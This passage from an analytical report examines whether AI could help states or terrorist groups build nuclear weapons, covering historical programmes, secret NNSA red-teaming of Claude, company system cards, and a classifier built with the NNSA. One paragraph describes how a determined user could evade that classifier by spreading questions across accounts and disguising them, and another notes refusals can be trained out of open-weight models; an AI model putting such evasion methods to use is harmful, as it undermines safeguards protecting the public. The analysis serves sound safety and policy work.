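| Iraq | mid-1970s | None by 1991 | More than 15 | Foreign equipment and published research |

Every later programme took longer than the first, although each began with the knowledge that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American design. When the Soviet chief designer asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. In 1944 Britain planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 its programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The British also had to give up on making an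 exact copy.

These figures have a serious weakness, which MacKenzie acknowledges. All these countries had to produce their own fissile material while they designed the bomb, and a country still waiting for its material has no reason to hurry the designers. The total time therefore doesn't show how long the design alone would have taken.

Two cases come closer to separating the tasks. The first is the Livermore laboratory, which opened in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's designs and to the American stock of material. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one left the tower that held the device standing. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955. However, its designers had chosen to try new ideas instead of copying designs that worked, so their failures show how hard it is to innovate more than how hard it is to build a basic bomb.

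Pakistan is the other case. According to news reports that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan a bomb design in about 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two weapons, but Pakistan still needed several years to master the design. One American official reportedly said that having the recipe doesn't mean the first cake will turn out well. If the reports are right, this is the best evidence that a lack of practical skill can delay a state that already has a design and material.

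The record of first tests counts against the theory. When MacKenzie wrote in the mid-1990s, every country that had followed the United States seemed to have succeeded at its first attempt. North Korea's first test, in 2006, fell far short of its planned power. But if the theory were right about how elusive the missing skills are, more of the earlier tests should have failed. Perhaps the new nuclear states recovered the skills during the years of preparation, or a basic design tolerates more mistakes than the specialists' stories imply.

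### How states get round the problem

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a state's programme. It does make early failures more common, raise the cost and delay the result, which gives other governments more time to detect the programme and respond.

States can also acquire the skills abroad. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapon scientists would go to work for states seeking nuclear weapons. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, finds that no such exodus took place. Successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists abroad for training, often under civilian energy programmes, and brought them home. South Africa sent students to American and European laboratories in the 1960s, and one of them later ran the country's atomic energy board.

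Carrigan's best example of tacit knowledge also suggests that the barrier can be low. Iran lost a number of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, because technicians made a small mistake when handling the parts. Nothing in the information Iran had obtained covered this problem. Iran's engineers found the cause themselves, and the mistake probably delayed them by weeks rather than years.

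Machines can replace some skills too. An ordinary computer can now do work that once occupied rooms full of people with mechanical calculators, and a state can buy much of the equipment that earlier programmes had to invent. Iraq was rich and determined, searched the published literature thoroughly and bought a great deal of equipment from Western companies, but its greatest weakness was a shortage of skilled people. When international inspectors examined its programme after the 1991 Gulf War, they found at least five weapon designs, each better than the last, but no final one.

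Iraq's failure also had other causes. Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which probably cut off one source of material, and its designers seem to have been aiming for a weapon that a missile could carry. A less ambitious programme might have got further. Money and published knowledge were not enough for Iraq in the 1980s, but the case doesn't show how much an expert adviser available at any hour would have helped.

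Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, is more pessimistic about technical barriers. He and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News that technology had stopped being a real barrier to making centrifuges during the 1970s and 1980s, and that there was now no way to stop countries from building them. If he is right, most states without nuclear weapons lack them mainly because they do not want them. AI might then save time for a state that could already build them, but it would change little else.

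### When outside help slows a programme down

In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery argues that new technology affects the spread of nuclear weapons less than people expect. After acquiring a technology, a state must still put it to use, fit it into a programme it may have organised around something else, and deal with other countries' attempts to stop it. Shortages of skilled people, poor management and weak motivation can all hinder these steps.

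His main example is the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who took centrifuge plans from a European company and later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and the European company had already abandoned the design. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler ones themselves took an average of two. Libya and Iran inherited the same problems. Khan said they lacked the infrastructure, the trained workers and the know-how.

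The network also exposed its customers. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they followed a shipment of parts from the factory to the ship where it was intercepted. Montgomery considers the spread of Khan's technology a net success for efforts to stop proliferation, because it slowed the customers' programmes and exposed them.

That may be too optimistic. North Korea chose a better version of the technology and learned to make the parts itself, probably by 2009. Montgomery replies that this did not speed up the North's first nuclear test, in 2006, but accepts that it has no doubt contributed to the size of the arsenal. Nobody can know how Libya or Iran would have done without Khan's help. Countries that look for outside help are often the least capable, so they might have been slow anyway.

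Unlike a shipment of centrifuge parts, an AI model can also correct a faulty plan, explain why a designer made a choice, and adapt its answer to the user's equipment. Its advice leaves no cargo for an intelligence agency to follow. Allison and Herzog (2025) make a similar objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, arguing that most states will already have people who know how to use commercial AI, and that it could take over some of the teaching that used to require personal contact. The historical record contains no such case, so assessing how far this is true depends on tests and expert judgement.

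Montgomery's argument still holds for the physical side of a programme. Even with excellent advice, a state must order materials, build large facilities and run them for years. Other countries can watch for all of this, and AI may also help them do so.

### Why material matters most to a terrorist group

A terrorist group might be satisfied with one crude bomb of uncertain power, whereas a state usually wants an arsenal of reliable weapons that its forces can deliver. The group therefore needs much less skill than a state. But it has less money, fewer specialists and nowhere to hide an enrichment plant, so its only realistic source of fissile material is somebody else's store.

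Specialists have long disagreed about whether a group that had the nuclear material could build a bomb. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that it could, using equipment anyone could buy. Edward Teller, Livermore's founder, dismissed the idea of a bomb built secretly in someone's garage as a myth. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, still concluding that terrorists could build a bomb but adding that they would need specialists in several fields and would face substantial problems even with written instructions.

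Even Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995), the leading advocates of the tacit knowledge theory, accept in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude bomb reasonably quickly. Selden, who had helped to design a bomb without access to classified information, thought decades later that a terrorist group could do it if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

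In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Lackner and Kara (2025) think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that a group might be able to make a crude device using information that is already public. If so, the main barrier to such a group is access to nuclear material, not secrecy about design. Most of that material is in heavily guarded facilities.

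Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting enough material for a bomb and, if it does, a 1 in 10 chance of making one that works. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. Perfect technical advice from an AI could raise that to 1 in 1,000 at most, because the group would still need the material. An unguarded store of material would raise it to 1 in 10. Material is the bigger barrier in this example, but a tenfold increase in the risk of nuclear terrorism would still be very serious.

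By the same calculation, if a group with the material would already succeed half the time, better advice could at most double the risk. AI can add most to the danger if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right that skill is a high barrier, and if AI can supply that skill.

Lackner and Kara therefore worry more about AI that helps thieves than about AI that helps designers. Their report grew out of two online meetings in 2025 between nuclear security experts and AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for the meetings. Participants generally thought AI would help an attacker most in choosing a facility and planning the attack, because it can quickly combine large amounts of scattered public information. Some doubted that the newest models add much, since older software can also search through a lot of data. These are expert opinions, and nobody at the meetings measured how much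 AI would help an attacker. At the most dangerous sites, a thief would probably still have to get past the guards in person.

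## Tests of AI models on nuclear weapons questions

Weapon designers can best judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone build a nuclear bomb, but in the United States they work under strict secrecy. As a result, the public knows that officials have tested AI models on nuclear questions but doesn't know the results. AI companies publish long accounts of how much their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but very little about nuclear weapons.

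### Secret tests of Claude

In April 2024 specialists from the NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed that nobody had used such an advanced model in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Working there allowed the testers to ask questions that contained secrets and to compare answers with classified designs. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and moved on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations that could run their own tests.

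The silence is hard to interpret. If the model had known nothing useful, briefly saying so might seem harmless. But any detailed report would have to stay secret, even a reassuring one, because a list of the model's mistakes would help readers work out the right answers.

It is also unclear who is testing Claude now. PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that the Trump administration ordered all American agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, not over the red-teaming. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology.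 The President had given agencies six months to phase it out. The testers who know most about nuclear weapons may therefore have lost access to a leading family of models, at least for a time.

Under an executive order of June 2026, companies can also volunteer to let the government examine new models up to 30 days before release. But according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration has kept the framework for these reviews confidential, and neither side has to publish the results or confirm that a company took part. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviews include nuclear questions.

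### What the companies publish

AI companies usually release a "system card" with each major model, describing its abilities and the company's safety tests. These cards used to cover nuclear weapons more explicitly. For its o1 model in 2024, OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear weapons. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) They questioned a version of the model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse, so that refusals would not hide the extent of its knowledge.

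In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which dangers to measure, and moved nuclear and radiological risks from the main list to a list of subjects for further research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers three areas under that policy and gives no nuclear rating. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, "High" for biology and chemistry, and below "High" for the ability to improve AI itself.

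Anthropic's recent system cards have a similar gap. The weapons assessment in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, covers chemical and biological weapons in detail. The card is more than 300 pages long, and its contents list has no nuclear heading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months earlier, reports that outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Anthropic considered their results in its overall judgement but gave them no section of their own, so readers can't tell whether anyone asked about nuclear weapons or what the model answered.

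Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still covers nuclear weapons, with a threshold for "Chemical, Biological, Radiological or Nuclear" misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, dates the current version to 17 April 2026. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company describes the subject as "information risks".

A combined category can still leave the nuclear part almost untested. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a CBRN section, but its threat models and tests focused on biology. The tests covered subjects such as virology and DNA synthesis. A company that finds a model safe on "CBRN" after such tests has learned very little about the model's nuclear risks.

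xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has been the frankest about leaving nuclear weapons out. In xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025), it states that it does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, and that strong existing efforts against proliferation keep the risk from its models generally low.

That reasoning has some force, because advice alone does not produce plutonium. But the existing controls work largely by detecting suspicious purchases and shipments, and a model might help a buyer avoid detection. Chemical weapons experts who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic rated its help at or near a specialist's level in areas that included planning how to acquire materials and keep the operation secret. Good advice of that kind would weaken the controls xAI relies on. A company that doesn't test its models on nuclear weapons questions is also unlikely to notice if its next model gets much better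 at giving such advice.

Secrecy may also explain why companies publish so few results on nuclear weapons questions, but it doesn't show that the results would be reassuring. Biologists outside government can write and mark an exam on viruses. Few people outside the weapons laboratories can say for certain whether a detailed answer about a warhead is right, and those who can are forbidden to publish the marking scheme. Anthropic says the sensitivity of nuclear information makes it hard for a private company to assess the risk alone.

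### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier

The most detailed public figures are for a safeguard rather than a model's abilities. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about building a weapon from innocent ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen, somewhat like an email spam filter. The company announced the classifier in August 2025.

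The NNSA and Anthropic could not exchange real data to test the classifier, because the NNSA had secrets to protect and Anthropic had promised its users privacy. They instead used synthetic prompts, which are invented questions of the sort a user might type. The NNSA supplied some examples, Anthropic generated hundreds more, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels matched the intended ones. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

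The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

#### What the three percentages imply

Anthropic did not publish how many of the prompts were harmful, but the percentages give it away. All the mistakes were missed harmful prompts. The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8 per cent of the whole set, so:

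share of harmful prompts = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 = about 73 per cent

An Anthropic spokesperson said the set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If it contained exactly 300, about 219 would be harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. None of them raised a false alarm, but by the statistical "rule of three" the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by 81, or about 3.7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 9 per cent.

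Both ranges assume that real conversations resemble the test prompts. The test probably overstated the classifier's performance, because Anthropic adjusted the classifier between rounds. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the company used the synthetic prompts for training as well as testing. If the final round included prompts from earlier ones, the score partly measures how well the classifier had learned those prompts. Networks that identify radioactive isotopes have the same problem when their training and test data come from the same simulator.

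#### From the test to real conversations

Almost three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear weapons has a harmless reason, such as study, worry about the weapons or interest in the film *Oppenheimer*. Suppose people have a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects in a month and 100 dangerous ones. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. The number of harmless conversations it would wrongly flag depends on its false-alarm rate, which the test could not measure precisely.

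| True rate of false alarms | False alarms in a month | Share of all alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 40,000 | About 1 in 420 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.01 per cent | 100 | About half |

All three rates are compatible with a perfect score on 81 harmless prompts. To show that the rate was below 0.01 per cent, Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 harmless prompts without a mistake.

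The classifier produced false alarms after Anthropic began running it on a share of its real traffic. News from the Middle East had made people curious about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic has not said how many. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and correctly labelled these as harmless. This arrangement is sensible, because a first check that uses little computing power can make some mistakes if a more careful one follows. But false alarms of this sort cluster during a nuclear crisis, when reviewers would least like to be distracted.

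The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying questions that Anthropic's own red-teamers typed during routine work. The red-teamers did not know about the classifier, which makes this a better test than the synthetic prompts, although the company gives no figures and its staff may not write like a real proliferator.

#### An attacker who keeps asking

Someone building a bomb would need help for months, which would give the classifier many chances to detect them. Suppose it checks only one conversation in ten and flags 95 per cent of the dangerous ones it checks. Each dangerous conversation would then have a slightly under 10 per cent chance of raising an alarm. The chance that 100 such conversations would all go undetected is about 1 in 20,000.

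This holds only if the chances are independent, and a careful user would try to make sure they weren't. He could spread his questions over many accounts, present each one as reactor physics or astronomy, and reuse wording that had worked before. The published detection rate is little guide to how often the classifier would catch him, because nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the people writing the synthetic prompts were trying to get past it.

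The NNSA wrote the indicator list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, so the list may leave out the most sensitive signs. But if it included them, and users could see when the classifier reacted to a particular technical idea, they could learn by trial and error which ideas the government considered important. The Department of Energy gave away information in much the same way when it sued *The Progressive* in 1979.

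### The critics

In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a story for Wired, Gault (2025) reported that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large AI companies, called the exercise "security theater". She argued that if the model had not been trained on sensitive nuclear material, a poor performance under the NNSA's questioning would show only that it lacked the data, not that the questions were thorough. A classifier based on such a result and on common nuclear knowledge would, she said, be a weak protection.

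She is right that one model's lack of knowledge proves little about the next model. Her criticism applies less to the classifier, which examines users' questions, so it can work even when the model has no good answer. Someone who spends weeks asking a chatbot how to build a bomb is of interest to the authorities even if the chatbot doesn't help him. The classifier can therefore help identify suspects, but it doesn't show whether Claude could help them, which the red-teaming was supposed to find out.

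Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists was more sympathetic. He took the concern seriously, though he did not find most current models very worrying. He wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which dangers it had in mind, and warned that people may trust a judgement too much when the work behind it is secret.

### Garbled diagrams

In 2025 Alex Wellerstein, the historian who wrote about the always/never requirement, informally tested some chatbots by having them draw nuclear weapons. The diagrams came out garbled. He has spent years studying what governments have released about weapon design, so he is well placed to judge the results.

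The trials help correct the idea that any chatbot will produce a blueprint on request, but they are poor evidence about uplift, which is how much further a novice would get with a chatbot than with a library. Wellerstein was not trying to measure this and had no comparison group. Drawing a labelled diagram is also a different skill from explaining physics in words, and image generators of that period often mangled simple labels on harmless pictures. A bomb-builder would care more about whether the model could find the mistake in a calculation.

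Most of the other public evidence is as old or older. The NNSA's announced tests began with models from 2024, OpenAI's nine specialists questioned a model from that year, and xAI's statement dates from August 2025. Such results go out of date quickly, so even an accurate 2024 test on nuclear questions may be almost no use for judging a model released this autumn. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, broke into the British test network that an older OpenAI model had failed to breach.

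### Measurements from biology

No company has published a comparable nuclear test for the 2026 models, so the best available evidence comes from biology and chemistry. The comparison is relevant because biologists also depend on tacit knowledge. If AI models can convey practical laboratory skills in writing, there is less reason to think that a lack of such skills will hold back bomb-builders.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on four sets of questions about laboratory work. For three of them, OpenAI's benchmark is roughly the score of a specialist who does better than 80 per cent of other specialists. For the fourth, a set of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the benchmark is the share of questions for which the experts' most common answer was correct.

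| Test | Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | If refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with pictures | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Mistakes planted in published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

In the last test, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves, introduced a realistic mistake and described the failed result. The model had to work out what had gone wrong. An experienced colleague does this for a beginner, and Iran's engineers had to do it for themselves when their centrifuges failed. The model beat the benchmark on this test but fell short on mistakes planted in published procedures.

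The right-hand column shows a problem that would affect any test of AI models on nuclear weapons questions. Safety training makes the model refuse some questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether it could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore also calculates an upper limit by counting every refusal as a correct answer. On the tacit knowledge questions, the two scores are 27 points apart, and the benchmark lies between them. Likewise, a public chatbot's refusal to discuss bombs doesn't show whether it could give correct information about them.

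Anthropic's trials went beyond exam questions. In one, six two-person teams had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop against an invented disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI, and three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Outside experts estimated that such plans would normally take about 72 working days. The trial was very small and every biologist had a doctorate, but the result suggests that a model can make up for missing specialist knowledge, the main handicap of the three young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment.

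The chemistry testers found faults that would matter more in bomb design. Mythos 5 made arithmetic mistakes, produced over-optimistic plans that it later had to withdraw, and lost track of requirements in long sessions. It also stated invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones, and the testers could tell them apart only by recalculating them. A trained physicist can do that, but a novice can't and may spend months building to a wrong number. Models that run their own calculations on a computer should make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but their results will still be wrong if they start from an invented figure.

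#### What a nuclear uplift test would look like

Testers could take most of their method from Livermore's exercise in the 1960s. They could ask several small teams of physicists to design a weapon on paper, giving some teams an AI model and the rest only ordinary search tools. Weapon designers would then judge the results without knowing which team had produced which. The difference between the two groups would show how much the model helps with design, but not how much it helps with obtaining material or building a weapon.

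A small trial could detect a large effect but would easily miss a modest one. Anthropic's chemistry trial had seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet. In a trial of that size, all seven would finish ahead of all three by chance only once in 120 times. The physicists in a nuclear trial would have to work in secret from the start, as their predecessors did. The NNSA could have run such a trial already without telling anyone.

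### Models that nobody monitors

A classifier like Anthropic's runs on the company's own computers, so it can't protect an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its internal numbers for anyone to download. Users can run such a model on their own machines, where nobody else sees the conversation, and can remove its tendency to refuse with some further training.

The classifier can therefore delay a determined user. If open-weight models reach a given level of ability a year after the best commercial ones, the delay for that level of help is about a year. That may be valuable while the NNSA or others learn what the models can do, but the delay ends when someone publishes an equivalent model, and nobody can withdraw that model once thousands of people have copied it.

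Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In a 2025 paper, *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text on dangerous biology before training models that were small by current standards (6.9 billion parameters). They then tried to teach the models the missing subject by training them on up to 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of text about it. The filtered models resisted this far better than models that had learned the material and then received safety training, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool.

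Anthropic tested a filter covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In results it published in August 2025, the filter lowered a model's score on harmful multiple-choice questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, which makes it hard to predict how well the method would work on a much stronger model. OpenAI reused an earlier filter of this kind for the open-weight models it released that month.

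Filtering training data seems likely to work less well for nuclear weapons than for viruses. Much of the danger in biology lies in facts about particular organisms, which a filter can look for. Bomb physics overlaps with reactor engineering, astronomy and the study of explosives, so removing all of that would leave a model that was bad at physics. A model that reasons well might still work out a credible design from what the filter left, as the Livermore physicists did from unclassified sources. Filtering could still deprive a novice of easy answers, especially about practical details that appear in only a few documents. It is also one of the few protections that remain after someone downloads the model.

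Published tests of filters also mainly measure what a model can recall or choose from a list. No published trial has compared people using a filtered model with people using an unfiltered one on the same nuclear design problem.

### ChatGPT at Los Alamos

Weapons laboratories have started using the same kind of model. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install o1 or a similar model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Most of the planned uses, such as protecting the power grid and treating disease, had nothing to do with weapons. But Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that the company also offered to help reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons, and said that researchers with security clearances would review those uses.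 Keating (2026) visited the laboratory for Vox and reported in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that ChatGPT was now on the supercomputers that process data from nuclear weapons tests.

A model that is useful to Los Alamos wouldn't necessarily be useful to a terrorist. The laboratory's scientists already have the designs, the material, the workshops and the records of more than a thousand American nuclear tests, so they can check a model's answer against the results of a real explosion. They may value it for writing computer code or searching old reports, which would save time without teaching them anything new about weapons. An agreement to install a model doesn't show that it helped, and neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has published a measurement of how much faster any weapons work has become.

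The arrangement is better evidence about states that already have capable scientists. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that Mythos 5 gave more help to users who knew more, and if that is also true of nuclear physics, a national programme would gain more from AI than a small group would. A government could run an open-weight model on its own secret computers, where no company's classifier could block its requests, and train it further on its own experimental results. The government would still need fissile material, so the time saved on design would matter most to a state that already had the material or was close to getting it.

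## Expert surveys and models of AI and proliferation

No public trial has measured how much AI would help anyone design a bomb or hide a nuclear programme, so forecasts rely on expert opinion and simulation. Most specialists consulted so far expect AI to save time for states that could already build a bomb, but not to enable many others to build one. A simulation by Allison and Herzog includes a worse possible outcome, in which AI makes secret programmes much harder to find.

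### What specialists expected in 2025

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) describes a year-long study of how AI might affect the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering such weapons, funded the study. The researchers began with a literature review and interviews. They then sent specialists a survey of about 150 questions and held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry worked through possible futures. The researchers preferred specialists who advise governments, because they considered much of the writing on the subject speculative.

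Between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question. Most agreed that AI could help with weapon design, particularly with simulations, if its developers had good data. They expected less from generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, especially for secret designs. They thought 3D printing and robots would help slightly in making non-nuclear parts, but some doubted they would be useful for the most sensitive components, such as plutonium cores. AI might also help engineers find faults in enrichment equipment, though a lack of data would limit this.

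Bajema and Zarka sum up the nuclear findings as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". AI can't produce fissile material or replace practical experience, and they don't think it makes a nuclear programme much cheaper or less risky. States that already have experts, money and secret data would benefit most. A small group would have to rely on public models, and many interviewees doubted that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions could act on the answers. Bajema and Zarka also argue that analysts pay too little attention to intent. A government that doesn't want a bomb won't build one just because AI has made it easier, and terrorists usually find conventional weapons easier to obtain and control.

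The survey produced more than 200 pages of answers, but the report summarises those on nuclear questions with phrases such as "most respondents" instead of percentages. If 12 of 20 people agreed, that would count as "most", yet the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of similar experts who agree would run from 36 to 81 per cent. Most respondents came from the United States and its allies.

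The appendix describes a danger that the verdict understates. It suggests that AI could help a new nuclear state more than an established one, whose designs are already refined. Combined with 3D printing and robots, AI might shorten the new state's programme, shrink its workshops and make them harder to detect. These gains could decide whether the state gets a bomb at all, because it might finish one before other governments noticed.

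### Theft and sabotage

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarises workshops that the forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Nuclear security experts repeatedly said the most severe outcomes would be the theft of enough material for a nuclear device and sabotage that releases a large amount of radiation. The forum concludes that an attacker's main obstacle is access to material rather than knowledge of how to use it.

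However, the experts did not rank theft against bomb design, because the organisers left out weapon development, which AI companies can't assess without secret information. The forum also suggests that testing the defences of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing AI models. This may be right, because a thief has to defeat those defences with or without a chatbot's help, but it would also suit the forum's members, which are AI companies and would otherwise have to do much of the testing.

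AI might help someone simulate an attack or deceive a site's staff with convincing false messages. It could also piece together public information about the site, the danger that Lackner and Kara's participants stressed. Civilian nuclear operators have long published a great deal about their work, which was safer when outsiders had to request the documents and read them one by one.

Nuclear sites rely on several independent layers of protection, so even modest help from AI matters if it works against all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past each of four layers, giving him an overall chance of 1 in 10,000. If AI doubles his chance at every layer, his overall chance rises sixteenfold, to 1 in 625, whereas doubling his chance at only one layer just doubles the overall chance.

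These workshops overlap with the meetings behind Lackner and Kara's report, and the same Vienna centre published Bajema and Zarka's study. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker support than it would be if they were unconnected.

### A roundtable and a newer survey

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) covers a roundtable of more than 60 people in Washington on 10 February 2026. They talked mostly about AI in nuclear command systems. Participants thought using AI for weapons research in existing nuclear programmes might be less risky than using it to advise leaders in a crisis. The federation recommended starting with uses where mistakes do less harm, such as maintenance and support for treaty verification.

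Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the clearest judgement on proliferation in a background paper for the roundtable's participants. It is his own view, not a finding of the roundtable. He argues that AI speeds up weapon design only where designers have plenty of data from real explosions, so the countries with the longest test records gain most. He thinks that without such data AI is unlikely to change which countries get the bomb or how fast arsenals grow. China is a possible exception because it has the money and computers but fewer test results. If it obtained more data or resumed full-scale testing, its designs might improve very quickly.

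*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Most were current or former American officials. The 42 who answered the nuclear section mainly feared an accidental war caused by a faulty AI warning. That section covered command systems and arms control but not bomb-building, so the answers don't show whether respondents worried about that too. In the section on chemical and biological weapons, 13 of 25 respondents thought AI favoured attackers and 3 thought it favoured defenders.

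### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog treat proliferation as a race between a state's ability to hide a nuclear weapons programme (P) and the ability of inspectors and other governments to find it (D). They score both on an invented scale. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so P minus D starts at −30. A negative difference means that detection has the advantage.

Allison and Herzog chose these starting values, which are not measurements, to express the common view that detection is well ahead. They call the index a heuristic, meaning an aid to thinking rather than a forecast.

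P follows an S-curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off towards 120, because even excellent technical advice can't remove every shortage of material. D rises in jumps, because governments have usually improved detection after a shock. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to wider powers for international inspectors. In the basic version, D rises from 50 to 55 after three years and to 59 after seven.

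#### When hiding overtakes finding

In the slowest of three scenarios, AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. P starts at a rate that would double it every three years if there were no ceiling. After *t* years:

P = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−0.23*t*))

Between years three and seven, D is 55. P reaches that level when:

e^(−0.23*t*) = (120 ÷ 55 − 1) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.2364

*t* = −ln(0.2364) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 6.27 years

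The state hiding its programme therefore gains the advantage after about six years and three months. The next improvement in detection, at year seven, raises D to 59, but P has already reached 60.

#### From a score to a risk

A second formula turns the difference between the scores into the chance that somebody detects a programme:

chance of detection = 10% + 90% ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

The chance never falls below 10 per cent, because a defector or a lucky discovery could always expose the programme. It is almost 100 per cent at the start, 89 per cent when D leads by five points, 55 per cent when the scores are equal, and 21 per cent when P leads by five. Most of the change happens while the scores are within five points of each other.

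Allison and Herzog also assume that a state starts a secret weapons effort about once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. They reach this figure by giving each of about ten technically advanced states a 0.5 per cent chance a year. They compare it with four secret efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, two of which had begun before 1991. This count leaves out any efforts that were never discovered.

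Soon after the crossing, the chance of detection falls to its 10 per cent minimum. The expected number of undetected attempts then grows by about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, a year. Over the 3.73 years left in the decade, this adds up to about 0.17, the figure Allison and Herzog report. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−0.17), or about 16 per cent.

#### The scenarios

The faster scenarios use the same ceiling but shorter doubling times. The middle one reflects the pace of improvement in computer chips and in OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025, and the fastest assumes that some AI abilities keep doubling every seven months. Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot", in which governments make three large improvements in detection, after one, three and six years. In another variation, more states attempt proliferation when hiding is far ahead of detection, which can make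 attempts up to four times as frequent.

The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

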